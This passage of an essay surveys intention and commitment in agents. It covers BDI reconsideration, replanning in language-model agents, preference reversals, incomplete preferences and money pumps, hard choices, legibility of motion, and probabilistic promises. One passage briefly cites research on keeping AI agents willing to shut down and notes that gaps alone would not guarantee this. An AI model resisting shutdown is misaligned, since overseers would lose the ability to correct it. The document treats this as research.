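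He is right that the test wouldn't transfer to another task. A robot that repairs computers has no average distance to its next job that it could use to decide whether to think again. But someone building a Tileworld agent cares more about whether the test improves scores than about what it is called. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge used Russell and Wefald's model to let an agent choose its reconsideration policy while it runs, and reported that this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. Van Zee and Icard have since written a version of Tileworld as an MDP, with several strategies for deciding when to think. If the MDP is small enough, a researcher can calculate the best possible score and measure how far each strategy falls short of it.

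In *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*, Boella (2002) explains commitment in terms of the time that planning takes. His agent starts with rough plans, each with a range of possible values, and refines them in rounds. Each round narrows the range but takes longer than the one before, and the delay reduces every plan's value. The agent scores the range by a weighted average of its top and bottom, and stops when another round would lower the score.

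For example, suppose the top and bottom count equally:

| Rounds of planning | Range of values | Loss from delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6 to 8.4 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

The agent stops after one round and adopts a partly finished plan as its intention. Boella argues that the agent then keeps to this plan because looking for another would take too much effort, so a theory of intention doesn't need to assume commitment separately. His argument supports philosophers who think intentions reduce to beliefs and desires.

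However, his argument explains commitment only where thinking takes a lot of time or computation. If someone gives the agent a finished plan that is slightly better, the agent doesn't need to search for one and has no reason to refuse. Many people would probably still keep their own plan, as most players did in the restaurant game after the rigged drift, even though they could clearly see the other restaurant.

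### Planning too often in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads a record of the task so far and chooses an action, and the result goes into the record. Many such agents follow the ReAct method, in which the model reasons in writing before every action. This gives them the chance to reconsider their plan at every step, as Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents do.

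Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, compared different planning frequencies in Crafter, a survival game where the player gathers materials and makes tools. Planning before every action used a lot of computation and made the agents worse at long tasks, but agents that never planned also did poorly. The researchers then trained a model to choose when to plan, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It learned from less experience and reached more complex goals than agents trained without this choice. It also got further when following plans written by people than it did alone.

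It isn't obvious why extra planning should lower the score when the agent has time to plan. One reason is that a model can replace a good plan with a worse one. The rule for reconsidering needs another term to cover this. If e is the chance that the agent wrongly drops a plan that is still the best, and L is what it loses by doing so, it should reconsider only when

pG > D + (1 − p)eL

Suppose p is 0.1, G is 4, D is 0.1 and L is 3. If e is 15%, the left-hand side is 0.4 and the right-hand side is about 0.5, so the agent should keep its plan, even though the penalty for thinking is small. If e is 5%, the right-hand side falls to about 0.24 and the agent should reconsider. A model that makes fewer mistakes when it replans can therefore benefit from replanning more often.

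Frequent replanning did help with tasks on simulated websites. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) used one language model to write plans and another to carry them out. The agent completed about 44% of the tasks when the planner wrote a single plan at the start, and about 54% when it updated the plan after every action.

The difference between the tasks may explain why the results differ. An agent that plans before it has seen a website has to guess which buttons and search results it will find, so each new page can show that the plan is wrong. In Crafter, the agent usually learns little from one more step across a field. In terms of the rule, p rises much faster on the websites. The two studies also used different models and training, so testing this explanation would require varying the amount of new information while keeping the agent the same.

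Language models can also switch between lines of thought too often while working on a single problem. Wang and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They tested two openly available reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult mathematics and science questions. Both models wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, and they switched more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. Other language models judged that at least one abandoned line of thought was correct in over 70% of the wrong answers.

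Part of this pattern would appear even if switching did no harm, because hard problems lead to more wrong answers and also give a model more reason to try something else. A correct line of thought may also have looked unpromising when the model dropped it. A second experiment gives better evidence that switching does harm. The researchers made the model less likely to use words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively", for a while after it began each new line of thought. This improved accuracy on all three sets of questions without further training.

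The change works much like the penalty c in the corridor. The model can still switch, but it needs a stronger reason, and the penalty ends once the model has tried the new idea for long enough to judge it fairly. As with the agent on the line with two goals, some resistance to switching can correct for noisy judgements, but too much would keep the model on an unproductive line of thought.

These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to the newest agents. The experiments also don't settle whether better models should plan less often. A stronger model makes fewer errors when it replans, which lowers e, but its first plan is also less likely to need changing, which lowers p. A designer has to measure both for each new model and task.

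### Is a written plan an intention?

A plan in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, serves some of the functions of an intention. Suppose a travel agent program has written "book the hotel in Rome, then find a train" and now has to choose its next action. If it had written "book the hotel in Milan" instead, the same model would act differently, although the world would be in the same state. The written plan is therefore a stored choice, like the variable g in the corridor. It also gives the model problems to solve, such as which hotel to book, and can leave later steps open.

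But the plan doesn't filter out alternatives, because no separate check removes them before the model can weigh them. At each step, the model reads the plan together with everything else in its record, including any attractive offer for Milan on the last page it opened. The plan also saves less computation than it does in IRMA. The model avoids writing out a new comparison of cities, but it still has to process the old plan each time it acts.

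The plan may also become inconsistent. If the model switches from Rome to Milan halfway through, the old line about Rome may stay in the record beside the new one, and later steps may follow either. In a long task, the program may shorten the record to make room and drop a condition such as "only if the hotel refunds cancellations". It would then have lost part of the intention, as would a person who forgot the condition.

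A designer can add the missing parts outside the model. The surrounding program can store the current plan, show it to the model at every step and delete the old version when the plan changes. It can also reject actions that conflict with the plan until a trigger such as a failed booking or a new user instruction occurs. The stored plan then works much like an intention in IRMA, because the program enforces the commitment even when the model would otherwise have reweighed its goals.

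## What if the goals cannot be weighed, or their weights change?

An intention can help an agent whose preferences change over time or whose goals can't be combined into one reward, but it is rarely the only solution. The proof that a perfect reward maximiser never needs to commit assumes that one fixed reward function scores all its choices. Without such a function, an agent that makes a new choice at every step can undo its own earlier work, even if it calculates correctly.

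### When a reward looks bigger close up

Suppose an agent can have 5 points at time 5 or 10 points at time 8. It values a reward of R points that is D steps away at

R / (1 + D)

This is a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, a common model of how people treat delayed rewards. The agent's preference depends on when it makes the comparison:

| Time of comparison | 5 points at time 5 | 10 points at time 8 |
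|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 10/9 = 1.11 |
| 3 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| 5 | 5/1 = 5 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

At time 0 the agent prefers to wait for the 10 points. After time 3 it prefers the 5 points, and at time 5 it takes them. The rewards haven't changed and the agent has learned nothing new about them. This is called a preference reversal.

The discount factor γ in an MDP never causes a reversal. The 10-point reward always comes three steps after the 5-point one, so it is always worth 2γ³ times as much to the agent, or about 1.46 times when γ is 0.9. A designer who controls how the agent discounts can therefore avoid reversals without giving the agent intentions.

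Even the hyperbolic formula doesn't have to cause a reversal. Suppose the agent discounts because the game might end at any moment, with a risk it doesn't know. With suitable beliefs about that risk, it gives the game a 1/(1 + D) chance of lasting D steps. At the start, the chance of lasting three steps is 1/4. By time 5, the game has lasted long enough to suggest that the risk is low, so the chance of three more steps has risen to 6/9. The 10 points are now worth about 6.7, so the agent waits. The reversal happens only if the agent restarts the formula at every step, ignoring what it has learned about the risk.

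People's preferences do seem to reverse. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023) discusses Bratman's example of Ann, who likes beer at dinner and a book afterwards, but can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer, she briefly prefers a second, although she feels no compulsion to drink it.

### Binding, resolute choice and resolutions

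An agent that foresees a reversal can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this strategy in the 1950s. At time 0, the agent values the 10 points at 0.28 more than the 5 points, so it would give up as much as 0.28 points immediately to make the smaller reward unavailable. Or it could arrange a fine of more than 2.5 points for taking the smaller reward at time 5. Binding works whatever the agent wants later, but it requires some means outside the agent, and it can backfire. If the 10 points disappear at time 4, an agent that has given up the 5 points gets nothing.

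The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, which needs no ropes or fines. A resolute agent picks its favourite course of action assuming it will see it through, and then does so even against its preferences at the time (Petersen 2023, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*). At time 5 the agent waits, although it values the 5 points more.

It is hard to explain why an agent would do this. At time 5, the preference it had at time 0 is in the past. If making the plan caused the agent to prefer waiting, its preferences have changed and it isn't acting against them. If the plan made it unable to take the 5 points, it has bound itself. A programmer can build a machine that carries out its first plan whatever it later prefers, but this shows only that resolute behaviour is possible, not that the agent has a reason for it at time 5.

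According to Bruxvoort, Holton treats a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to be deflected from doing it. This account relies on the agent not comparing 5 with 2.5, ideally at any point before time 8.

The philosopher Alida Liberman objects that temptation should affect both intentions. If a strong desire to know what happens next tempts someone to watch another episode instead of working, it should also tempt them to reconsider their resolution to turn off the television. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which a wish to be someone who carries out their plans can support.

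Bruxvoort thinks this desire could give way too, because temptation makes some reasons more noticeable than others. She adds that effective people don't keep every resolution. For example, an athlete who follows a training plan too rigidly may get injured. Her solution is to develop a character that isn't tempted. The nearest equivalent for a machine is to change how it discounts future rewards.

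Liberman's objection also applies to the override in a BDI agent. Suppose the agent intends to wait, and its override fires when a rival plan is worth at least 1 point more than the current one. At time 5, the rival is worth 5 and the current plan is worth 2.5 with discounting or 10 without it, so the override fires only if it uses discounted values. An intention therefore protects the agent only if the override doesn't depend on the preferences that have changed. The agent doesn't need an intention if the designer can fix the discounting or the agent can bind itself.

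An agent shouldn't always side with its earlier preferences, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman suggests considering how the agent will see its choice once the plan is over. Suppose Ann plans to stop at one beer. At the end of the evening, she will be glad if she did and regret it if she didn't, which supports sticking to her plan.

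### Can an agent form an intention because having it pays?

Ann benefits from carrying out her intention, but the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which the benefit comes only from having the intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention, and if you pass, the money is in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

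Suppose avoiding a day's illness is worth $1,000 to you. The possible results are:

- intend to drink and then drink: $999,000;
- intend to drink and then change your mind: $1,000,000;
- never intend to drink: $0.

The second result looks best, but an agent that can predict its own choices can't plan to get it. The million dollars gives the agent a reason to want the intention to drink, but tomorrow afternoon it will have nothing to gain by drinking, so it won't drink if it reconsiders. If it knows this at midnight, it hasn't settled on drinking, and the scanner finds no intention.

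A resolute agent could pass the test, because it would carry out the plan. It would end up with $999,000, while the agent that always reconsiders gets nothing. Bratman still thinks a rational agent wouldn't drink. Someone who has the money and didn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret once the afternoon is over. His regret test therefore supports Ann's plan but not this one.

A machine that stores g = "drink" intends to drink only if it is set up so that g will normally lead it to drink. A program that stores g before midnight and deletes it afterwards has no such intention, because it was never going to act on g, though a scanner that read only g would wrongly detect one. An agent can't acquire an intention just because it would benefit from having it, but it may be able to change itself, or have its designer change it, so that it really would act on the intention. The puzzle is unusual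 in requiring an intention, because the billionaire pays for nothing else.

### When the agent can't rank its goals

An agent whose preferences never change can still be unable to compare two of its goals. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer one pot if we add a dollar to it.

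The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but can't rank either against the album. A single reward function can't represent these preferences. It would have to score the egg with a dollar higher than the egg alone, so the album's score could equal at most one of theirs. The album would then rank above or below at least one of them.

The gap can cost the agent money. Suppose it starts with A+, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A. Its preferences allowed both swaps, but it now has the egg without the dollar. An agent that decides each swap by tossing a coin loses the dollar a quarter of the time. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Some writers on AI safety have used such losses to argue that any sufficiently advanced agent will maximise a single expected utility.

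Thornley replies that the agent only needs an extra rule against choosing anything it likes less than an option it previously turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B will then refuse to swap B for A. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it has no preference between A and B.

The rule is safe if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out what it would choose later. It can fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose a thief steals the album after the first swap, and someone then offers the agent a choice between the plain egg and nothing. Both options are worse than A+, so the rule, taken literally, forbids both, although the agent should take the egg.

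The rule also takes only the past into account. Suppose the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, which is A plus a dollar. The agent does not strictly prefer B to A. Under another proposed policy, which is to trade only for something it strictly prefers, the agent refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. In his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley accepts that agents can do badly in this kind of case if they consider only one trade at a time.

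Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality rule avoids this by comparing whole plans. The agent rules out a plan if it prefers another available plan, and it also avoids plans that were worse than an alternative at an earlier stage. In the last example, the agent rules out keeping A because it prefers swapping twice to get A+. It may still swap once and keep B. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, as long as its preferences don't form certain kinds of cycle.

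The agent can therefore avoid being exploited without forming an intention. It has to remember what it gave up, but it doesn't have to settle on a goal. After swapping A+ for B, it could still swap B for a painting that it can't rank against any of the other options. An intention isn't enough to prevent exploitation either, because an agent that commits to swapping A+ for B and then B for A will lose its dollar by carrying out its plan. To avoid this, it has to compare that plan with the alternatives before adopting it.

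### Does the rule give the agent a ranking after all?

One objection is that the rule makes the agent take a sunk cost into account. A+ is no longer available when the agent chooses between B and A, so it is unclear why having once had it should matter. This objection has some force against the rule as a requirement of rationality. It is less of a problem for a designer, because the agent needs some way to choose between B and A, and the rule prevents a loss without overriding a preference.

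John Wentworth raises a different objection in a discussion of Petersen's post: once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it could rank everything. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might choose the water next time. Wentworth replies that behaviour after the choice can be what matters. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes using preferential gaps to keep AI agents willing to shut down. Petersen agrees that gaps alone wouldn't guarantee this, and says the proposal adds other requirements.

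Remembering past options can also make choices look like preferences. After giving up A+, the agent will always keep B rather than take A. Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose the options are divided into groups, here {A+, A} and {B}, so that the agent can rank options within a group but not between groups. Under certain conditions, at least one option from each group stays open to arbitrary choice, in this case A+ and B, however many choices the agent faces.

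*Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, discusses the further argument that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in ways that complete them. For example, suppose an agent has two goals that it can't weigh against each other. If a coin lands heads, someone will offer it 3 points on the first goal for 1 point on the second. If it lands tails, the offer is the other way round. Before the toss, the agent has four plans:

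| Plan | Average gain on first goal | Average gain on second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only after heads | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only after tails | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |

Accepting either offer beats refusing both, so the agent has a reason to commit before the toss. If it does, it will act as though a point on one goal counted as much as a point on the other.

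Petersen replies that his results rule out such gains from changing the agent's preferences. In this example, his rule already excludes refusing both offers and lets the agent adopt any of the other three plans without ranking them. But the agent has to choose a plan before the toss and follow it. If it waits until afterwards and accepts half the time at random, it averages only 0.5 on each goal, which is worse than accepting either offer. Either an intention formed in advance or a fixed weight for each goal would prevent this loss.

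### Can commitment settle a hard choice?

Petersen's rule leaves the agent to choose arbitrarily between the remaining plans. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this is a mistake for many important choices. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that a choice can be hard even when we know all the facts and can compare the options, because the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Careers in medicine and architecture might be on a par for someone, because each is better in some ways and they are roughly similar in value overall.

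In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes choices between options that are on a par from cases of uncertainty, vagueness or options that can't be compared at all. She thinks nothing about the options forbids a coin toss in those other cases. When options are on a par, she thinks how they compare never justifies a coin toss, though an outside reason such as lack of time might.

Chang's alternative is commitment. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of choosing a partner. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for them to spend their life with. If they drift into a life with Harry without committing to him, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. They may still intend to stay with him, but commitment in Chang's sense does more than an intention because it gives them more reason to choose him.

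This raises a problem that philosophers call bootstrapping. If deciding on something created a new reason to do it, people could justify bad choices just by making them. Bruxvoort notes that Holton avoids this by denying that the second intention in a resolution creates new reasons. On Chang's view, commitment can create reasons only in hard choices, which limits the problem. Commitment can make Harry a better choice than Tom if they were on a par, but not if Harry was clearly worse. Critics can still ask why a decision creates reasons in the first case but not the second.

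Chang thinks machines can never commit in this way. A designer could add points to whichever option the machine picks, so that the machine then ranks it first. For Chang, however, people commit by putting themselves behind an option. Whether a machine could do this depends on what kind of self it has, so being able to store a choice isn't enough.

Chang proposes that AI systems should recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she calls this a necessary fix for aligning AI with human values. A machine that forces a ranking on options that are on a par distorts those values, and at scale the distortion becomes misalignment. She leads a project at Oxford's Faculty of Law to develop the idea into a framework called the Parity Model.

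The proposal depends on machines being able to detect hard choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents relying on multi-objective optimisation can't identify incommensurable options. Suppose an agent compares two jobs by salary and commute. If it weights each factor, it gets a total score for each job, and one score is almost always higher. If it has no weights, it can only report that neither job is better on both counts. But that is also true when one job pays $50,000 more and adds a minute to the commute, which is an easy choice for most people.

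A designer could look for hard choices by testing whether small improvements change people's judgements, as Thornley does with the extra dollar. But people may also ignore a small improvement because they are unsure or not paying attention. Wang adds that asking a person isn't enough in many settings where agents make decisions. A delivery robot can't stop at every junction to ask whether punctuality or a quiet street matters more.

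A designer could reduce these interruptions by storing a person's answer as an intention and applying it to similar choices until something relevant changes. The person would still make the choice. If nobody is available to answer, a rule like Petersen's can at least prevent the agent from choosing something worse than it could have had. An intention therefore lets the agent act, but on Chang's view it doesn't settle which option is better.

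### When the worst-served goal counts

Sometimes an agent can compare its goals perfectly well, but adding them up gives the wrong answer. Imagine a robot that waters two plants. Each day it has 2 litres of water and must give it all to one plant, so it adds (2, 0) or (0, 2) to their totals. After two days, its designer scores it by the smaller total:

| What the robot does | Totals after two days | Average score |
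|---|---|---|
| Waters the same plant twice | (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each day | (2, 2) half the time, otherwise (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 1 |
| Alternates | (2, 2) | 2 |

No fixed weights will make the robot alternate reliably. With equal weights, all these results add up to the same number, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. With unequal weights, it waters the more important plant on both days and scores 0.

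The robot can solve the problem by planning to water the left plant today and the right plant tomorrow, which scores 2. It can do equally well by remembering how much water each plant has had. If the totals are (2, 0) after the first day, watering the right plant raises the smaller total from 0 to 2, while watering the left plant leaves it at 0. The robot therefore picks the right plant without having planned the second day in advance.

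With this memory, the robot can be an ordinary reward maximiser. The designer includes the totals in the state and rewards the robot each day for any increase in the smaller total. These rewards add up to the final score. As with the robot that had to pass both pillars on the same side, a larger state solves the problem, so an intention would work here but isn't necessary.

Memory is better than a rigid plan when the robot can make mistakes. Suppose it has a 20% chance each day of watering the wrong plant. If it follows fixed steps, it scores 2 only if it makes a mistake on neither day or on both. The chance of this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so its average score is 1.36. A robot that checks the totals will aim for the dry plant on the second day and succeed 80% of the time, for an average of 1.6. A robot with the broader intention to water both plants could do just as well, but it would have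 to check the totals too.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies problems of this kind. The agent receives a separate reward for each goal, and a utility function turns the totals into a score. This function can be linear, such as a weighted sum, or non-linear, such as the smaller total. If it is non-linear, researchers have to specify whether the agent should maximise its average utility or the utility of its average totals. When the robot tosses a coin, its average utility is 1, but its totals average (2, 2), which has a utility of 2.

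The right measure depends on what the designer cares about. If each robot looks after its own two plants, average utility is the better measure, because one robot's surplus doesn't help another robot's dry plant. If thousands of robots fill two shared tanks and only the final levels matter, each robot can choose a tank by tossing a coin and the tanks will fill almost equally, so the robots hardly need a plan or a memory of past totals.

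Keeping track of totals can require a lot of computation as the number of goals grows. With ten plants and one watering a day, there are about 4 trillion possible sets of totals after 100 days, far too many for the robot to calculate a separate action for each. If it plans to water the plants in rotation, it only needs to remember which comes next. A simple rule, such as watering the driest plant, would also avoid the calculation. But when goals interact in more complicated ways, a good rule may be hard to find, and a plan can save the agent from working through all the possible totals.

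## Does commitment make an agent easier to predict and to work with?

Commitment makes an agent easier to work with, mainly because others can rely on its goal staying the same. It doesn't always help them find out what the goal is. An agent can commit to a destination and still take a route that hides it, and a reward maximiser that hasn't committed to one can show where it is heading sooner than a person does.

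### Legibility, predictability and stability

An agent can be easy to anticipate in three ways:

- It is legible if someone who doesn't know its goal can guess the goal from its early actions.
- It is predictable if someone who knows its goal can guess its actions.
- It is stable if someone who knows its goal can rely on the goal not changing.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished legibility from predictability in 2013, in research on robot motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a robot that reaches for one of two neighbouring targets. A straight path is predictable because an observer who knows the target would expect it, but at first it looks much like a straight path to the other target. A path that curves away from the other target early is more legible because it reveals the goal sooner, although it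 is longer.

To measure legibility, researchers need a model of the observer. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses a formula from Dragan and colleagues:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C₁ − C₂) / exp(−C₀)

P(G) is the probability the observer gave goal G before seeing the agent move. C₁ is the length of the path so far, C₂ is the length of the shortest path from the agent's current position to G, and C₀ is the length of the shortest path from the start to G. If the path so far is a detour on the way to G, C₁ + C₂ is larger than C₀ and G becomes less likely.

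Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right, and the robot wants the right-hand one. With lengths in units of 10 cm, the probability that the right-hand cup is the target is 0.61 halfway through a straight reach. If the hand instead passes through a point 15 cm to the right, the probability halfway is 0.76, and the path is about 4 cm longer.

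The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the path, with more weight on the early part. According to *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020), Dragan and colleagues also penalise long paths, which stops the robot from exaggerating too much. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability separately, by how probable each step is to an observer who already knows the goal. By these measures, exaggeration can make a path more legible but less predictable.

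A legible route needn't be longer, though. In the simplified fork from the restaurant experiments, an agent going to the pizzeria can walk north first or east first, and either route takes six steps. Walking north first would also suit an agent going to the noodle bar. If the weights fall from 6 for the first step to 1 for the last, the northern route has a legibility score of 0.62 and the eastern one 0.96. Someone who knew the agent was going to the pizzeria would have no reason to expect one route rather than the other, so the two routes are equally predictable.

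Legible movement seems to help the people nearby. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites experiments in which legible movement conveyed a robot's goal better and improved people's sense of safety, comfort and trust. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) cites a finding that people needed less effort to plan their own movements around a robot whose motion indicated its goal. But the legibility score presupposes that the robot has a goal, so an agent has to settle on one before its movement can reveal it.

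A robot with a speaker or a screen can announce its goal without taking a detour. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that signalling through movement is relevant where no explicit channel exists. Both announcements and movements reveal only the agent's current goal. Suppose the agent in the corridor tells a friend that it is coming to the west restaurant, and the friend waits there, unable to see the corridor. After the gust, a reward maximiser turns round and never meets the friend, while a committed agent still arrives, two steps late.

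A reward maximiser is also predictable to someone who knows its reward, its model of the world and its situation. If the friend knew all this and saw the gust, she could compare 4 points with 6 and go to the east restaurant herself. To predict a committed agent, she needs to know its destination and what would make it reconsider. Which agent is easier to predict depends on what the observer knows. A programmer running a simulation has all the information needed to predict the maximiser, while a pedestrian passing a delivery robot has almost none. If the maximiser tosses a coin to break a tie, even the programmer can't predict the result without access to the coin.

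### Working out the goal at a fork

Suppose an agent at a fork is going to either A or B, and an observer gives each a probability of 0.5. One path leads only to A and the other leads to both. An agent bound for A takes either path with probability 0.5, and one bound for B takes the A-only path by mistake with probability 0.05. If the observer sees the agent take the A-only path, Bayes' rule gives

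P(A | A-only path) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.91

If the agent takes the open path instead, the probability that it is heading for A falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475) = 0.34. The open path also leads to A, but an agent heading for B nearly always takes it, while one heading for A takes it only half the time.

Now suppose that an agent bound for A takes the A-only path 80% of the time, as people did when the fork came after six steps. An observer who knows this gives A a probability of 0.94 after seeing the agent take the A-only path and 0.17 after seeing it take the open one. The observer therefore learns more from either path when the agent has a habit of self-binding.

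The same method works for a whole route. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, multiply the probabilities of all the actions so far:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(action₁ | goal) × P(action₂ | goal) × …

This assumes that the agent has had the same goal throughout. If it may have switched, old evidence is less informative about its current goal. Suppose the observer assigns A a probability of 0.91 and then loses sight of the agent for five steps. If the agent has a 1% chance of switching goals at each step, the probability of A falls to 0.87. With a 5% chance, it falls to 0.74. Legible behaviour helps the observer reach 0.91 quickly, but the observer can rely on that figure later only if the agent's goal is stable.

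### What people do when someone else is there

Cheng and colleagues ran four versions of their navigation game, with 50 players in each, to test whether having company changes how people commit. The first group played alone in a private room. The second group saw another agent on the same map and believed that a person in another room controlled it, although it was a reward maximiser. The third group played in pairs across a table. The fourth group played alone while someone sat behind them reading a book. As before, the tenth round contained a rigged drift that left the player nearer to the other destination.

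| Who else was there | Players who kept to their first destination after the rigged drift | Average extra steps in each of the first nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56% | 0.51 |
| A reward maximiser in the game | 88% | 1.67 |
| A person in the game | 92% | 1.00 |
| A bystander with a book | 86% | 0.53 |

Having company strengthened commitment in all three cases, although it made the players' routes after the rigged drift less efficient. The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the table. In the 2023 experiment, 70% of people who played alone kept to their first destination, so two samples of lone players differed by 14 percentage points on nearly the same game. When Cheng and colleagues earlier compared 88% and 86% with that 70%, the effect of a bystander was only borderline (p = 0.054). If we pool both groups of lone players, 63% kept to their first destination,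 still well below 86%.

The presence of another player also changed which destination people chose. The instructions said that the players' tasks were independent and that both could go to the same place. Even so, people ended up at a different destination from the reward maximiser in 70% of rounds, and from another person in 66%. When the maximiser was first to move towards one destination and away from the other, people went elsewhere 71% of the time. The person moved first in only 29 rounds, and in those the two players ended up at different destinations 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

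Cheng and colleagues compare this to a car park, where most drivers won't take a space that another driver is already approaching. They suggest that people treat a visible intention as a claim. If so, another person's claim can override someone's commitment to their own plan. Players kept going after an inconvenient drift but were more willing to give way to someone else. In rounds where one agent revealed its destination before the other, players kept to the destination they had first shown about 97% of the time. When a player and the maximiser revealed the same destination at the same moment, this fell to 77%.

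The third change was that the observer model took longer to identify people's destinations when another agent was in the game, especially when that agent was a person. Cheng and colleagues think that players were waiting to see what the other would do. The reward maximiser didn't wait, and it revealed its destination first in 81% of rounds. From a position between the two destinations, it had three equally good moves, two of which revealed a destination. It therefore had a two-in-three chance of revealing one at each step and, without drift, about a 96% chance of doing so within three steps. This agent, which had no commitments, was easier to predict at the start, but it would have turned round after an unlucky drift.

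These results are mixed evidence for the idea that people commit so that others can tell what they intend. People committed more strongly in company, even when the other person took no part in the game. Cheng and colleagues also point out that children can make joint commitments at about three, whereas children in the dot game committed on their own only at six, so committing with others may come first. But the tasks for the two ages were very different. Players with a bystander also revealed their destinations no sooner than players who were alone, which is surprising if people commit to show their intentions. The bystander was reading, though, so a fairer test would have someone visibly watch the screen.

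### Staying on one target as a group

Agents that want the same thing can still fail because they pursue different targets. Suppose three hunters must all chase the same animal to catch it, and each picks one at random. They all pick the same one a quarter of the time if there are two animals, and one time in sixteen if there are four. Giving every hunter an equal share of the catch doesn't solve this, because they still have to choose the same animal and stay with it.

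In *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, Tang, Gong and colleagues compared people playing a real-time hunting video game with two computer models. People hunted well together even when there were many possible targets. In the "imagined We" model, each hunter acts as part of a group with one shared goal, and infers that goal from what everyone is doing. In the Reward Sharing model, the hunters have a common reward but no joint commitment.

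The Reward Sharing hunters hunted well with a single target, but as the number of targets grew, their teamwork broke down and they mostly hunted poorly. The imagined-We hunters resisted the other targets much as people did, and they matched people's intentions better in simulated mixed teams.

This is good evidence that a shared reward doesn't guarantee a shared target. It is weaker evidence against multi-agent reinforcement learning in general, where agents learn together from rewards, because the comparison tested only one model. A team trained for long enough with many targets might learn a convention, such as always chasing the animal nearest the middle of the group. The team could then coordinate without inferring anyone's intentions, as long as any new members also knew the convention.

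### Promises under uncertainty

Artificial agents can also make explicit promises. If one robot promises to free a tool by three o'clock, another can plan its afternoon without knowing anything else about the first robot's work. But the first robot may not be able to guarantee the result. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, therefore define a commitment by a set of promised states Φ, a deadline T and a probability p. The agent has to follow a policy such that

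Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | s₀, k) ≥ p for every k

S_T is the state at the deadline, s₀ is the starting state, and k indexes the MDPs the agent thinks it might be in. A robot that isn't sure how long its job will take has to keep the promise with probability p whichever possibility turns out to be true.

This kind of commitment fixes an outcome and leaves the steps open. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent moves between two states, A and B, and promises to be in A at the end. Staying in A by a known action earns 2 points a step, and moving between the states earns nothing. Another action has an unknown reward, which the agent can discover by trying it. Suppose that action earns 4 points a step in B and 1 in A. If an agent with ten steps knew this from the start, it would go to B, stay for eight steps and return, earning 32 points. Without the promise, it would earn 36 by staying in B to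 the end. Waiting in A would earn 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that letting the agent adapt its policy as it learns never increases its maximum regret, which is the most it could lose compared with an agent that knew the true MDP and kept the same promise.

The probability p is calculated at the start, so an agent can keep its promise and still disappoint its partner later. Suppose an agent promises to reach D in two steps with a probability of at least 0.8. Its first step leads to B 80% of the time, and from there it can certainly reach D. Otherwise it lands in C, where no plan gives it more than a 50% chance of reaching D. The agent could even give up there and still have kept its promise, because it reaches D through B 80% of the time. A partner who needs to know when things have gone wrong should also ask the agent to promise a warning.

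### How selfish agents can agree on a plan

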